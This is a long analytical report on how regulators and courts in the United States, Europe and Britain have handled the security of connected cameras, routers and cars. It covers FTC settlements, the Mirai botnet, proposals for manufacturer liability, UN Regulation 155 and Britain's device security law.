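The FDA reviews the security of a pacemaker before it goes on sale, but no American regulator does this for a home camera or a router. Strangers have watched owners through their own insecure cameras and opened files on their home networks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought several cases on behalf of owners. Hackers have also used hijacked devices to knock websites offline, which hurts people who never bought the devices. The law has given these people almost no help.

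### Two early settlements

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives its customers if, for example, it calls an insecure camera secure. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test resembles the risk-utility test because both weigh harm against benefit, whereas deception depends on what the company told its customers.

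The first case over a connected household product was against TRENDnet, a California company with about 80 employees that sold cameras under the name SecurView. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of TRENDnet, Inc.*, describes a setting that let owners choose whether viewers needed a password. From about April 2010, the setting did not work on 20 models, so anyone with a camera's internet address could watch. In January 2012, a hacker discovered this and described it online. Others then posted links to the live feeds of nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs.

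TRENDnet had no process for tracking reports of vulnerabilities, and it learned of the breach from a customer who had read about it. It released a patch and emailed registered owners within about four weeks. The FTC announced a settlement in September 2013, about 19 months after the patch, so the FTC's order cannot have prompted the patch. The order required TRENDnet to tell customers about the flaw, give them two years of free help with the update and run a security program, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC (2014) made the order final the following February.

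ASUS, a Taiwanese hardware maker, settled with the FTC in February 2016. It had advertised that its routers could protect a home network from hackers, but according to the FTC, every router came with the username "admin" and the password "admin". Owners could plug in a hard drive and reach their files over the internet, and a flaw let outsiders skip the login page by typing a particular web address. In February 2014 hackers got into more than 12,900 of these drives. The router's update tool often showed the software as up to date when a newer version with critical fixes was available.

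Ad Law Access' *FTC Announces Settlement with ASUS over Insecure Routers and Cloud Services* (2016) notes that the FTC accused ASUS of unfairness and deception. The order requires a security program with independent audits for 20 years. To address the failure of the update tool, ASUS must also notify owners about updates and let them sign up for direct security notices.

Neither company paid anything under its settlement, but a company that violated its final order could face a civil penalty, then up to $16,000 per violation.

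### Why half of the D-Link complaint failed

The FTC sued D-Link's Taiwanese parent and its American subsidiary in January 2017, and D-Link fought the case in court. *The D-Link Systems’ Consent Order Explained*, by Cause of Action, a legal group that represented the company, calls it the first litigated case on how Section 5 applies to the security of connected devices. The parent objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, much as the Korean parents of Hyundai and Kia did later, and it dropped out of the case.

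The FTC alleged that D-Link promised "advanced network security" but sold cameras with a built-in login that used "guest" as both username and password. Its mobile app also stored login details in readable text. The complaint contained one count of unfairness and five of deception.

In September 2017 Judge James Donato dismissed three of the six counts in the FTC's case against D-Link, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*. Two deception counts failed because the FTC had not identified clearly enough which statements misled buyers, or when D-Link made them. Donato treated deception as a kind of fraud, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2017), and federal rules require a plaintiff to describe fraud in detail.

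The unfairness count failed because the FTC had not identified an injured consumer. According to JD Supra, the agency alleged no financial loss and no incident in which anyone's data was exposed. It argued that hackers could easily find and exploit the devices, but Donato called this "a mere possibility of injury at best". He also noted that the FTC had investigated thoroughly and that the flaws had supposedly existed for years.

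The Jeep owners lost for a similar reason, although they lacked standing, while the FTC failed to meet its statute's requirement of substantial injury. TRENDnet and ASUS had exposed real people, so the FTC would have had a stronger unfairness claim against them. Donato suggested that the claim against D-Link might have survived if the FTC had tied it to the company's promises, presumably because buyers would then have overpaid, as the Jeep owners argued they had.

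The judge allowed the FTC to rewrite the dismissed counts, and the other three deception counts continued. In November 2018 he declined to decide the case without a trial, according to WSGR's *FTC Settles Data Security Case* (2019). D-Link settled in July 2019 and paid no penalty, according to CyberScoop's *FTC settles with device maker D-Link, requires ‘comprehensive’ security effort*.

The order sets much more precise requirements for D-Link than earlier orders set for TRENDnet and ASUS. D-Link must plan for likely attacks, test products before release, update firmware automatically and accept reports from researchers. Outside assessors must check D-Link's security program every two years for ten years, and they cannot rely solely on management's word. D-Link must also give registered owners 60 days' notice before it stops providing security updates, according to JD Supra.

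Because deception cases depend on a company's promises, a maker of cheap cameras can reduce its legal risk by changing the claims on its packaging, especially if the FTC has to wait for a breach before it can prove unfairness.

### Ring and the first large payment

Ring, which Amazon bought in February 2018, sells doorbells and indoor cameras. In May 2023 the FTC accused it of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in bathrooms and bedrooms over several months.

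The complaint also described attacks by outside hackers, who tried passwords stolen from other websites or guessed thousands of common ones until one worked. Ring suffered several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but did not offer multifactor authentication, a second check at login, until 2019. Hackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, and some used the cameras' speakers to shout racist insults at children.

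Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, delete videos it had collected before 2018 and use multifactor authentication for employees and customers. The FTC later sent more than $5.6 million to customers in 117,044 payments, or about $48 each. That is far too little to compensate a family for a stranger speaking to a child in her bedroom, but it is more than customers got from the other three settlements.

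Ring made a second login step compulsory in February 2020, more than three years before the FTC's order, so the order mostly confirmed an existing change. Vice had published several investigations into a wave of Ring hacks in December 2019, and customers filed a class action that same month, according to EFF. Because the publicity and the lawsuit came together, the dates don't show which mattered more.

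| Company and year of settlement | Known victims | Legal theory | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet, 2013 | Owners of nearly 700 cameras | Deception and unfairness | None |
| ASUS, 2016 | Owners of more than 12,900 storage drives | Deception and unfairness | None |
| D-Link, 2019 | None alleged | Deception, after the court dismissed the unfairness count | None |
| Ring, 2023 | About 55,000 customers | Deception and unfairness | $5.8 million |

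### ASUS and D-Link after their orders

If the orders worked, criminals should have found fewer ways into ASUS and D-Link products afterwards. The best available comparison comes from Al Alsadi, Sameshima and colleagues (2022), in *No Spring Chicken*, who analyzed 17,720 samples of malware aimed at connected devices from 2015 to 2020. They extracted the code that broke into devices and matched it to 68 vulnerabilities. The table counts the vulnerabilities they list for six makers:

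| Maker | FTC order | Vulnerabilities attacked | Samples using the most common one | Newest one published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Link | 2019 | 5 | 272 | June 2020 |
| ASUS | 2016 | 1 | 6 | August 2018 |
| Zyxel | None | 4 | 78 | February 2020 |
| Netgear | None | 3 | 107 | June 2020 |
| TP-Link | None | 1 | 4 | February 2019 |
| Huawei | None | 1 | 921 | December 2017 |

These figures don't show whether makers under an order did better than the rest. D-Link has the most vulnerabilities in the table, but four of its five became public before it settled, and the data end only 15 months after the settlement. ASUS looks much better, but so does TP-Link, which had no order. The counts also aren't adjusted for how many devices each company sold, which matters because criminals prefer popular models. A fair test would compare each maker's infections per device in use over several years before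 and after an order.

Two incidents reported in 2025, while ASUS was still under its order, make it hard to argue that the orders solved the problem. In May the security company GreyNoise reported that attackers had installed a backdoor in about 9,000 ASUS routers, and updating the software did not remove it. In November SecurityScorecard, another security company, described a campaign that had taken over roughly 50,000 ASUS routers worldwide, most of them old models.

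Old models are also D-Link's main problem. One of the vulnerabilities in the malware study dates from February 2015, and the security company Fortinet found botnets still using it in late 2024. In 2024 D-Link told owners of some old storage devices and business routers to replace them, because it would not fix serious flaws in products it no longer supported. The FTC's order covers home routers and cameras and binds D-Link's American subsidiary. Even for those products, a 60-day notice that support is ending does not keep the device secure afterwards.

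Makers that were never under an order had the same trouble. In January 2024 the US government announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. An order can make a company organize its security work better, but none of these orders requires a company to support a router for as long as people use it.

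### Mirai and the harm to strangers

On September 20, 2016, a denial-of-service attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. In this kind of attack, so many machines send requests that a site cannot answer its real visitors. The site stayed up at first, but the security provider that had been protecting it for free withdrew, and the site went offline for several days. A month later, a similar attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted internet access along the US East Coast. Butler cites an estimate that the traffic reached 1.2 terabits per second, then the largest amount on record.

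The traffic came from cameras, video recorders and routers infected with malware called Mirai. Mirai searched the internet for devices and tried a list of factory usernames and passwords, so it could take over a device within minutes if the owner had never changed the password. Butler cites a figure of more than 2.5 million infected devices by April 2017, while later research put the peak at about 600,000 infected at one time.

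Many of the devices contained parts from Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer. Three days after the Dyn attack, it announced that it would recall some older cameras it had sold in the United States. Unlike the Jeep recall, this one had no safety regulator backing it or publishing how many cameras were returned. Xiongmai also sold circuit boards and software to other companies, which put their own names on the finished recorders, so owners could not easily tell that the recall had anything to do with their recorder. Al Alsadi and colleagues report that malware also targeted a backdoor in devices based on Xiongmai's products that became public in February 2020, more than three years after the recall announcement.

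No device maker is known to have paid a victim of Mirai. The three men who created the malware pleaded guilty in 2017, and a court ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. Butler cites a survey that estimated the average cost of one denial-of-service attack at $500,000, about four times that amount.

### Butler's case for making manufacturers pay

Butler thinks botnet victims should be able to sue the makers of the hijacked devices. Modern product liability already protects bystanders, so a pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed can sue the carmaker even though she never bought the car. Courts have almost unanimously allowed such claims when the maker could have foreseen that someone like her would be hurt. Butler argues that botnet victims are also foreseeable bystanders, because industry reports had warned about hijacked devices for years.

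The maker would argue that a hacker caused the harm. Butler's reply draws on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to find him and caused a fatal crash. The court held the station liable, even though it drove neither car, because its contest gave listeners a reason to drive recklessly. A camera with a known default password similarly gives hackers an opportunity, though unlike the station, which encouraged the race, a camera maker does not encourage hacking.

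Butler also wants courts to recognize a duty to patch. The existing duty to warn does little, because a hijacked camera usually keeps working and its owner has little reason to act on a warning. Warning the website under attack would not help either, since it has no relationship with the maker and nothing to fix. The maker can often update the camera remotely. Under Butler's proposal, the maker would be liable if it failed to patch a serious vulnerability that it knew or should have known about, and a court would weigh the cost of the patch against the risk. He leaves open what should happen if an owner refuses the update.

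The economics support his argument. Suppose 100,000 cameras carry out one attack that costs the victim $500,000, or $5 per camera. A fix that costs $5 per camera would pay for itself by preventing that one attack. But neither the owner nor the maker bears the harm, so neither has a reason to spend the $5.

The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling in the cities' case against Hyundai and Kia gave some support to this reasoning. A botnet victim could argue that a camera maker, like a carmaker, breaches its duty when it designs the product, before any criminal is involved.

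Limits on damages remain a serious obstacle for victims. Butler cites estimates that an attack can cost as much as $1.5 million, of which technical support and damaged equipment may account for little more than $100,000. If the economic loss rule excluded everything else, a victim could recover about 7% of the total. Causation is also harder to prove than in the car cases, because one maker's cameras may have sent only 5% of the traffic, and the website would have gone down without those cameras. The victim would need a court to divide responsibility among dozens of companies, some with no American office to sue.

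### Nash's narrow route in Britain and Ireland

Nash (2023), in *Smart Device Manufacturer Liability and Redress for Third-Party Cyberattack Victims*, asks the same question under British and Irish law and proposes a smaller duty. A maker would be negligent only if it failed, within a reasonable time, to apply an available patch for software in the device, or to write one for its own software once someone had found a vulnerability. It would not have to find every flaw in its products. Device makers often build on free software such as Linux, and public databases list its known flaws, so tracking them is fairly easy.

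No British or Irish court has held a manufacturer liable to a stranger whom a criminal attacked with its product. A claimant would therefore have to establish a new duty of care under the test from *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). The test requires that the harm be reasonably foreseeable, that the claimant and the manufacturer have a close enough relationship, and that it be fair to impose the duty.

A home router normally blocks connections that nobody inside the home has requested. But a camera that owners can watch from work has to be reachable from outside, so it makes the router leave an opening, called a port. Hackers scan for these openings automatically, which weakens any claim by a maker that it did not expect them to reach the camera. Nash cites a 2019 analysis of a botnet that added about 33,000 devices in 31 hours through an unpatched vulnerability. A Japanese government project had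 found about 189,000 devices reachable from the internet by August 2022, of which 52,000 had weak usernames or passwords.

The relationship between the two sides is harder to establish, because courts usually treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a careless act and the harm. Nash relies on *Breslin v Corcoran*, in which a driver left his car running outside a coffee shop and a thief took it and injured a pedestrian. The Irish Supreme Court held that the driver was not liable, but said someone may be liable if the crime was "the very kind of thing which he was bound to expect". Nash argues that this test fits an unpatched camera better than a car left running for a few minutes, since attempts to hack the camera are practically certain.

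A maker that doesn't send a patch has failed to act, and the law is reluctant to hold people liable for not preventing harm by others. An exception applies to someone with special control over the source of the danger. The Irish Supreme Court considered this exception when University College Cork sued the operator of two dams over a flood. It asked whether the burden of a duty would be reasonable compared with the benefit, and whether a court could define the duty precisely enough. Nash thinks a duty on device makers would meet both conditions because they alone control the software and new British and European security rules set out what they must do.

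Even so, Nash expects a claimant to recover only the direct costs of an attack, such as extra network capacity and emergency security services. Nash compares these to the cost of cleaning acid off a ship's deck, which an English court allowed even though the deck was undamaged. Estimates for small and medium-sized businesses range from $120,000 to $218,000 per attack. Lost profits, up to $84,000 an hour, would be pure economic loss, so the victim would have to bear them.

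The comparison with the ship is the weakest step, because acid changes the surface of a deck, while a server is unchanged once a flood of requests stops. Nash accepts that such a claim would be very difficult to win. In 2023 Nash also knew of no successful consumer claim over a smart device's defective security, and suggests this is because hacked devices usually still do what their owners bought them for.

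### How botnets changed after 2016

Mirai's creators published its code, and other criminals built on it. All the malware that Al Alsadi and colleagues dated to 2015 and 2016 relied on guessing passwords. Later samples kept doing so but also attacked particular flaws, and the number of vulnerabilities they targeted grew quickly:

| Year | Vulnerabilities attacked |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 |
| 2018 | 15 |
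| 2019 | 27 |
| 2020 | 63 |

Some of the increase may reflect better data, because the researchers had more complete collections for the later years. The age of the vulnerabilities is more revealing, because malware began using them an average of 29 months after they became public. Attackers on desktop computers and servers typically begin within days or at most a few months. Such old vulnerabilities would be of little use if owners installed patches, and the researchers concluded that the targeted devices rarely, if ever, receive them.

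The Meris botnet consisted of 250,000 routers from the Latvian company MikroTik, and the largest group ran software 21 versions behind the latest stable release. MikroTik had released newer software, so a duty only to write patches would not have stopped Meris. The automatic updates in D-Link's order come closer to solving this problem, because they don't rely on owners to install patches.

Botnet attacks have grown far larger than Mirai's. In late 2025 the internet company Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 26 times the estimate for the Dyn attack, from a botnet made up mostly of television boxes. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced an operation against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, including cameras, recorders and routers. The authorities targeted the botnets' operators and control servers, as they had with Mirai,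 and did not ask the makers of the infected devices to pay.

### California's law and the new fight over routers

California passed a law on connected devices in 2018, two years after Mirai, effective January 1, 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give each device reasonable security features that suit its function and the information it handles. If people can log into a device from outside the home network, a reasonable feature can be either a unique password for each unit or a requirement that the owner choose a new password before first use. Britain's ban on shared default passwords took effect in 2024.

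Only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the California law; victims cannot sue under it. No official is publicly known to have used it. Companies may have complied anyway, because making a separate version for California would cost more than giving every unit its own password. But rivals, retailers and foreign regulators were pushing companies toward the same change, so it is hard to credit the law with it without an enforcement case or a company's own explanation. The law's most specific provision, on passwords, addresses the method Mirai used in 2016. By the time the law took effect, botnets were attacking dozens of flaws that a unique password would not fix, and the law does not specify how long a maker must provide updates.

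More recent action against router makers has been as much about China as about security flaws. In February 2026 Texas sued TP-Link, a leading seller of home routers that began as a Chinese company, under the state's consumer protection law. Texas alleged that TP-Link misled buyers about its security and its ties to China, which the company denies. Like the FTC, Texas is relying mainly on what the company told its customers.

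The federal government went further in March 2026. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment before sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers unless the government grants an exception. This market-access rule also affects American brands, because they make most of their routers overseas. The restriction depends on where a router is made, so a foreign-made model needs an exception even if it updates automatically, and manufacturers of American-made models do not have to show that they will provide any updates. Models approved earlier can stay on sale, and people can keep using the old routers that botnet operators prefer.

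## UN Regulation 155: no security process, no sale

Under UN Regulation 155, which the European Union and Japan apply to cars, a carmaker can sell a model only after showing an official authority first that it has a working process for finding and treating security risks, and then that it has protected that model. The American restriction on new routers, by contrast, does not depend on how the manufacturer handles security.

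### How a carmaker gets approval

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) requires a carmaker to first apply for a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to protect its vehicles from attack. The system must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes an audit in which officials assess the system and interview the company's staff. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the approval authority that issued it can withdraw it sooner.

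The carmaker then needs approval for each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronics and outside connections. It must assess the risks to that type, take proportionate measures against them and test that the measures work. Every assessment has to consider the threats listed in an annex, including break-ins through a company's servers, as in the Kia and Subaru cases, and interference with remote keys and immobilizers.

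The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the carmaker left a listed threat out of its assessment or failed to protect the car against a risk it had identified. The carmaker writes its own risk assessment, as St. Jude did, but someone outside the company reads it before the first sale.

Once the cars are on the road, the company must watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities, deal with them "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. If the reports or repairs are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, which puts its vehicle approvals at risk. Under this duty, Fiat Chrysler would have had to tell a regulator about the Jeep's open port roughly six months earlier than it did.

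A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires carmakers to have a similar system for managing software updates, so that an updated car remains secure, safe and legal.

### Where the rule applies

In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 6, 2022, and all new vehicles since July 7, 2024, with later dates for vehicles built in small numbers. Japan was already enforcing the rule before July 2022, according to *Automakers, Regulators Take On Cybersecurity* by Keysight, which sells testing equipment. Great Britain's requirement dates from June 1, 2026, and applies only to new types, according to *UN R155 compliance* by VicOne, a car security vendor.

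Countries adopt the regulation under a 1958 treaty on vehicle standards, which the United States and China have not joined. According to *UN R155* (2023), from the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA's security guidance is voluntary, and so is the self-assessment tool that Canada described to a UN working party.

### The models that left Europe

The regulation's clearest effect was to remove several older cars from European showrooms. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, reported that Volkswagen was withdrawing the Up city car and the Transporter T6.1 van, and that Porsche was withdrawing the petrol versions of its Macan SUV and its 718 Boxster and Cayman sports cars. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to stop making older models that did not meet the standard.

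Volkswagen and Porsche both gave cost as the reason. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said keeping the cars would have meant fitting a completely new electronic architecture, which would be "simply too expensive". A spokesperson for the company's commercial vehicles said the T6.1 had too little time left to justify the investment and its successors were already on sale. Porsche told reporters that redeveloping the electrical architecture would cost too much and take too long (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The Cayman GT4 RS was unaffected, possibly because cars built in small numbers had later deadlines.

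The Porsches stayed on sale where the rules were looser. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* (2023) reported that Porsche planned to keep building the petrol Macan in Leipzig for markets outside the EU until the end of 2025. A Porsche spokesperson said the EU accounted for only a third of Macan sales, according to The Gentleman Racer's *Porsche Phasing Out Macan & 718 Boxster/Cayman* (2024), citing a German car magazine.

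In the invented example, a fix cost the maker much less than the profit at stake. For Volkswagen and Porsche, a redesign would have cost more than they could earn from it, because their models were old and had only a few years of sales left. They chose to withdraw those models from the market. Continuing to sell them without approval was not realistic, since the maximum fine, according to Autocar, is €30,000 per vehicle.

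The regulation offered easier terms for older designs. For types first approved before July 2024, a company without a certified system could show that it had adequately considered security during development. If a protection on the official list was technically impossible, the company could substitute another. Volkswagen and Porsche still withdrew models, which suggests that the rule required more than new documents. The withdrawals don't show that those cars were dangerous, and they didn't make the ones already on the road more secure.

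The rules affected companies with newer designs less. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rules had no effect on its model range because all its architectures met the requirements. Hogg (2024) suggested in Fortune that the withdrawals might help Chinese brands gain market share in Europe.

### Contracts, audits and new work for suppliers

Carmakers have published little about how many people they hired or what they spent. S&P Global, a market analysis firm, expects the heaviest burden to fall on established manufacturers with many models. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) covers research at two large European manufacturers, one of cars and one of trucks. According to the paper, new regulations and standards are forcing the industry to develop security assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a vehicle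 is secure enough. The two companies also hoped the work would improve how they develop vehicles.

Much of a car's software comes from suppliers, as the Jeep's radio did, but only the vehicle manufacturer can get approval under Regulation 155. The manufacturer has to show that it manages the risks its suppliers create, and the Vehicle Certification Agency expects it to pass security requirements down the supply chain, partly through contracts. The agency warns suppliers that these requirements may differ between carmakers.

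Suppliers have responded by getting their own certificates. The German engineering company IAV says it had its security system certified in November 2024, partly to help customers prove that their supply chains comply. MarkLines' *KOSTAL Automobil Elektrik wins ENX Vehicle Cybersecurity Certificate* reports that Kostal, which makes car electronics, was the first company to pass a new industry audit.

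Progress has been uneven, at least according to firms that sell help with the rules. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *Compliance and certification for UNECE R155/R156* says many companies, especially smaller ones, still struggle with the requirements. Trustonic, a security vendor, thinks some large suppliers have met the challenge while others are catching up (*One year of WP.29 and GSR2*). Both firms have a commercial reason to describe customers as unprepared.

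The rule has also complicated adapting cars for disabled drivers, which few people expected. Companies that do this work used to connect their controls to the car's electronics. REHACARE's *UN Regulation R155 complicates vehicle adaptations for accessibility* (2025) shows a car in which small motors on the steering column work the turn signals, lights and gear selector, because the carmaker had blocked digital access. In 2026, UN working groups were discussing easier rules for some added equipment.

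### Does a certificate reward paperwork?

In Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral*, Carnegie Mellon University professor David Brumley says that carmakers he has spoken to treat Regulation 155 as "a report that's written, not action", and that enforcement is weak. As an example, he says Audi shipped cars until at least 2024 with FreeImage, image software that has well-known vulnerabilities and is no longer maintained.

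Brumley also runs a company that sells security testing, so he has an interest in the complaint, but he named a specific product that others can check. The example is weaker than it appears, because a known flaw in a component matters only if an attacker can reach it, and some of these cars may have been approved under the easier terms for older types. But if Audi's assessment missed the software altogether, the authority should have found the gap.

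UN officials had a similar worry from the start. Regulators at a 2022 workshop concluded that the rule worked mainly through the risk assessment. They warned that companies would benefit less if they treated the annex of threats as a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022).

Another weakness is that one country's authority can certify a company's management system while another country's authority approves its cars. The second authority then has to trust an audit it did not carry out, and it may be unclear which authority should receive the yearly reports. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Comments filed a few weeks earlier had objected that this would have "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities. The proposal was still under review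 when GlobalAutoRegs listed it.

Vulnerability counts can't yet show whether Brumley is right. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, processed 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the car industry between February 2024 and March 2025, according to Silicon Saxony. Without a comparable figure from before the rule, this doesn't show a trend. The number of reports could even rise because of the rule, since carmakers now have to look for problems.

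### What happened to keyless theft

Relay attacks are a better test because the same organization has tried them on new cars for years. Many cars unlock and start when the key is nearby. In a relay attack, one thief holds a device close to the key, perhaps outside the owner's front door, and a partner holds another next to the car. The devices extend the key's signal, so the car unlocks and starts as if the key were beside it.

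ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, has tested keyless models since 2018. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* reported in June 2026 that only about 15% of more than 800 models were adequately protected. That sounds like failure, but the figure includes every model since the tests began, so old results hide recent progress. Earlier totals appear in CarLock Systems' *ADAC*, from an anti-theft vendor, and subtracting them gives a rough result for each period:

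| Period in which ADAC added the models | Models added | Protected | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2020 | 360 | 4 | 1% |
| May 2020 to January 2023 | 207 | 25 | 12% |
| January 2023 to June 2026 | About 233 | About 91 | About 39% |

The calculation in the last row uses 800 for "more than 800" and assumes that ADAC did not revise old results. Even if the true share is several points lower, recent models are far better protected than those from before 2020.

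Regulation 155 may have contributed, but the improvement began before it applied. ADAC dates the spread of better technology to 2020. That year the British consumer group Which? (2020) asked the makers of 33 car brands what they were doing about the attack. Two had fixed it across their whole range, and another 12 had a fix but fitted it only to some models. So these carmakers knew how to stop the attack two years before the EU required anything, and bad publicity and rising thefts were already pushing them to do it.

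About 60% of the recent models still failed, although the regulation's annex lists remote keys as a target. This is probably because the regulation requires proportionate measures but does not require cars to pass a relay test. Canada's immobilizer rule, by contrast, required a particular kind of protection.

### How long the duty lasts

The most expensive part of Regulation 155 may be its lack of a fixed time limit. The management system has to cover a vehicle type until none of its cars are in use, which could be decades after production ends.

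The VDA, which represents German carmakers and suppliers, considers this duty impossible to meet. Its *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) points out that a carmaker must choose a car's hardware before anyone knows what attacks the car will face. Makers of standard software support it only for a limited time, and engineers who could be working on new cars would have to maintain obsolete tools. The VDA wants each manufacturer to set a date when active security support ends, with different periods for different parts of the car. After that date, the manufacturer would only have the general duty to monitor its products.

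ADAC and several other associations oppose the change. They argue that manufacturers should not be able to decide alone when a car's life effectively ends, and that owners should not have to give up a roadworthy car because its updates have stopped.

The existing duty is less absolute than either side suggests. Official guidance quoted by the VDA lets a company plan for the end of support, and mentions disconnecting functions that the car does not need. Unlike a router, a 15-year-old car could lose its internet connection and still do its main job. But the legal position is uncertain enough that in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what basis there is for duties after production ends, and what happens to cars whose manufacturer goes out of business.

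### Did American buyers get safer cars too?

A carmaker that redesigns a model's electronics for Europe has good reason to sell the same design in the United States, because maintaining two versions costs more and means more software to test. The management system also covers the whole company, so engineers who learn to assess risks for European approval will probably work the same way on American models. But nobody appears to have checked this by comparing the American and European versions of the same cars.

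Some of the improvement in American cars had other causes. Ford introduced a heavily encrypted electrical architecture in the F-150 pickup and the Mustang Mach-E for the 2021 model year, according to autoevolution's *Porsche Will Discontinue ICE-Powered Macan in Europe Due to Cybersecurity Concerns*. That was before the EU rule applied, and the F-150 is mainly an American product. Fiat Chrysler began adding secure gateways even earlier, after the Jeep hack.

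Porsche's decision shows the limits of relying on European rules. Keeping an old model's electronics was cheaper than redesigning them, so Americans could keep buying a car that Porsche no longer offered in Germany. European rules are most likely to improve cars sold elsewhere when a company is designing a new car anyway.

The regulation also may not cover the online services connected to a car. Kia needed a certified cybersecurity management system to launch new models in Europe from July 2022, two years before researchers found the flaw in its website. The Subaru flaw also exposed cars in Japan, which had by then been enforcing Regulation 155 for more than two years.

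## Britain's device security law and the European rules

Since April 29, 2024, cameras, routers, smart toys and other connected household products have had to meet security requirements to be sold in Britain. These requirements are much lighter than Regulation 155. The maker declares that its product complies, and no official checks the product before it is sold. The European Union is now introducing stricter security requirements, along with a product liability law that makes it easier for injured people to sue over insecure products.

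### Three duties for makers

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 gives manufacturers three duties. They cannot sell devices with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a way to report security flaws and tell researchers when to expect a reply and progress updates. They must also publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, which they cannot later shorten.

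The duty on updates is weaker than it looks, because the law sets no minimum period for providing them. A maker could promise one year of updates for a router that people keep for ten years and still comply. McFadden and colleagues proposed in 2019 that every device's software be updatable, but British law only requires companies to state how long they will provide updates.

According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, a company that puts its own name on someone else's device counts as a manufacturer. That would include the brands that sold recorders built on Xiongmai's parts. Importers and retailers have duties too. The rule does not cover medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers, or most computers and tablets without a cellular connection. Cars have been exempt since February 2025 because they have their own security rules.

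The law allows large penalties. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and ignoring an official notice can be a crime. A company that leaves a breach uncorrected can also face penalties of up to £20,000 a day, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

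### Advice instead of fines

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the law. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS spent the year advising companies, buying products to test and "building evidence for future enforcement". Its staff assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 makers' vulnerability disclosure policies. The report does not give the number that failed.

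OPSS also publishes lists of its formal actions. The list for October 2025 to March 2026 includes action over toys, foaming soap and building products, but none under the device security law. It includes a network cable, but only because of the cable's fire rating. The earlier lists for April to September 2024 and April to September 2025 have no heading for device security.

Any effect so far has therefore come from the threat of penalties, from advice, and from retailers that don't want to stock illegal products. Many companies had changes to make when the law took effect. Just before then, DSIT's researchers looked at 70 companies' public information and found evidence that 24 explained how to report a flaw. For 34 of the 70, they could not tell whether the company had published how long it would provide updates.

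The same study surveyed manufacturers, but only 33 of the 394 it had identified took part, partly because some feared revealing that they did not comply. Nineteen of the 33 already had a reporting contact for all their products, and nine had published update periods for all of them. Most found the requirements simple, apart from the one on update periods. Old stock was a bigger worry, because the law applies to any product still on sale, even if it was made before the law took effect. Some manufacturers expected to scrap such products or sell them outside Britain.

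### Eight years of checking company websites

The longest record of how makers behave comes from Copper Horse, a British security company whose reports the IoT Security Foundation publishes. Its researchers visit the websites of popular retailers around the world and note who makes the best-selling connected products. They then check whether each maker gives security researchers a way to report flaws. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the results for all eight years:

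| Year | Makers with a vulnerability disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% |
| 2019 | 13.30% |
| 2020 | 18.90% |
| 2021 | 21.60% |
| 2022 | 27.11% |
| 2023 | 23.99% |
| 2024 | 35.59% |
| 2025 | 40.53% |

In 2025, 199 of 491 makers had a policy. The share fell in 2023 because the sample grew from 332 makers to 446 and took in more obscure companies. The number of makers with a policy rose that year from 90 to 107.

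The overall share counts each maker equally, however many devices it sells, so it is a poor guide to whether a typical buyer's device comes from a maker with a policy. The share also depends on which companies enter the market. Of the 68 makers that the researchers added in 2025, only 16, or 23.53%, had a policy. Without them, the share would have been about 43%.

### Did the British law change anything?

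The headline figures show little sign that the law made a difference. In 2022, two years before it applied, the researchers projected that slightly under 40% of makers would have a policy by 2025, and the actual share was almost exactly that. The share grew by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025.

However, the projection was for the smaller sample of better-known companies. The larger sample started lower and still reached the projected level, so the law may have sped up adoption even though the long-term trend doesn't show it. In the larger sample, the share rose by 11.6 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, the biggest yearly increase in the series.

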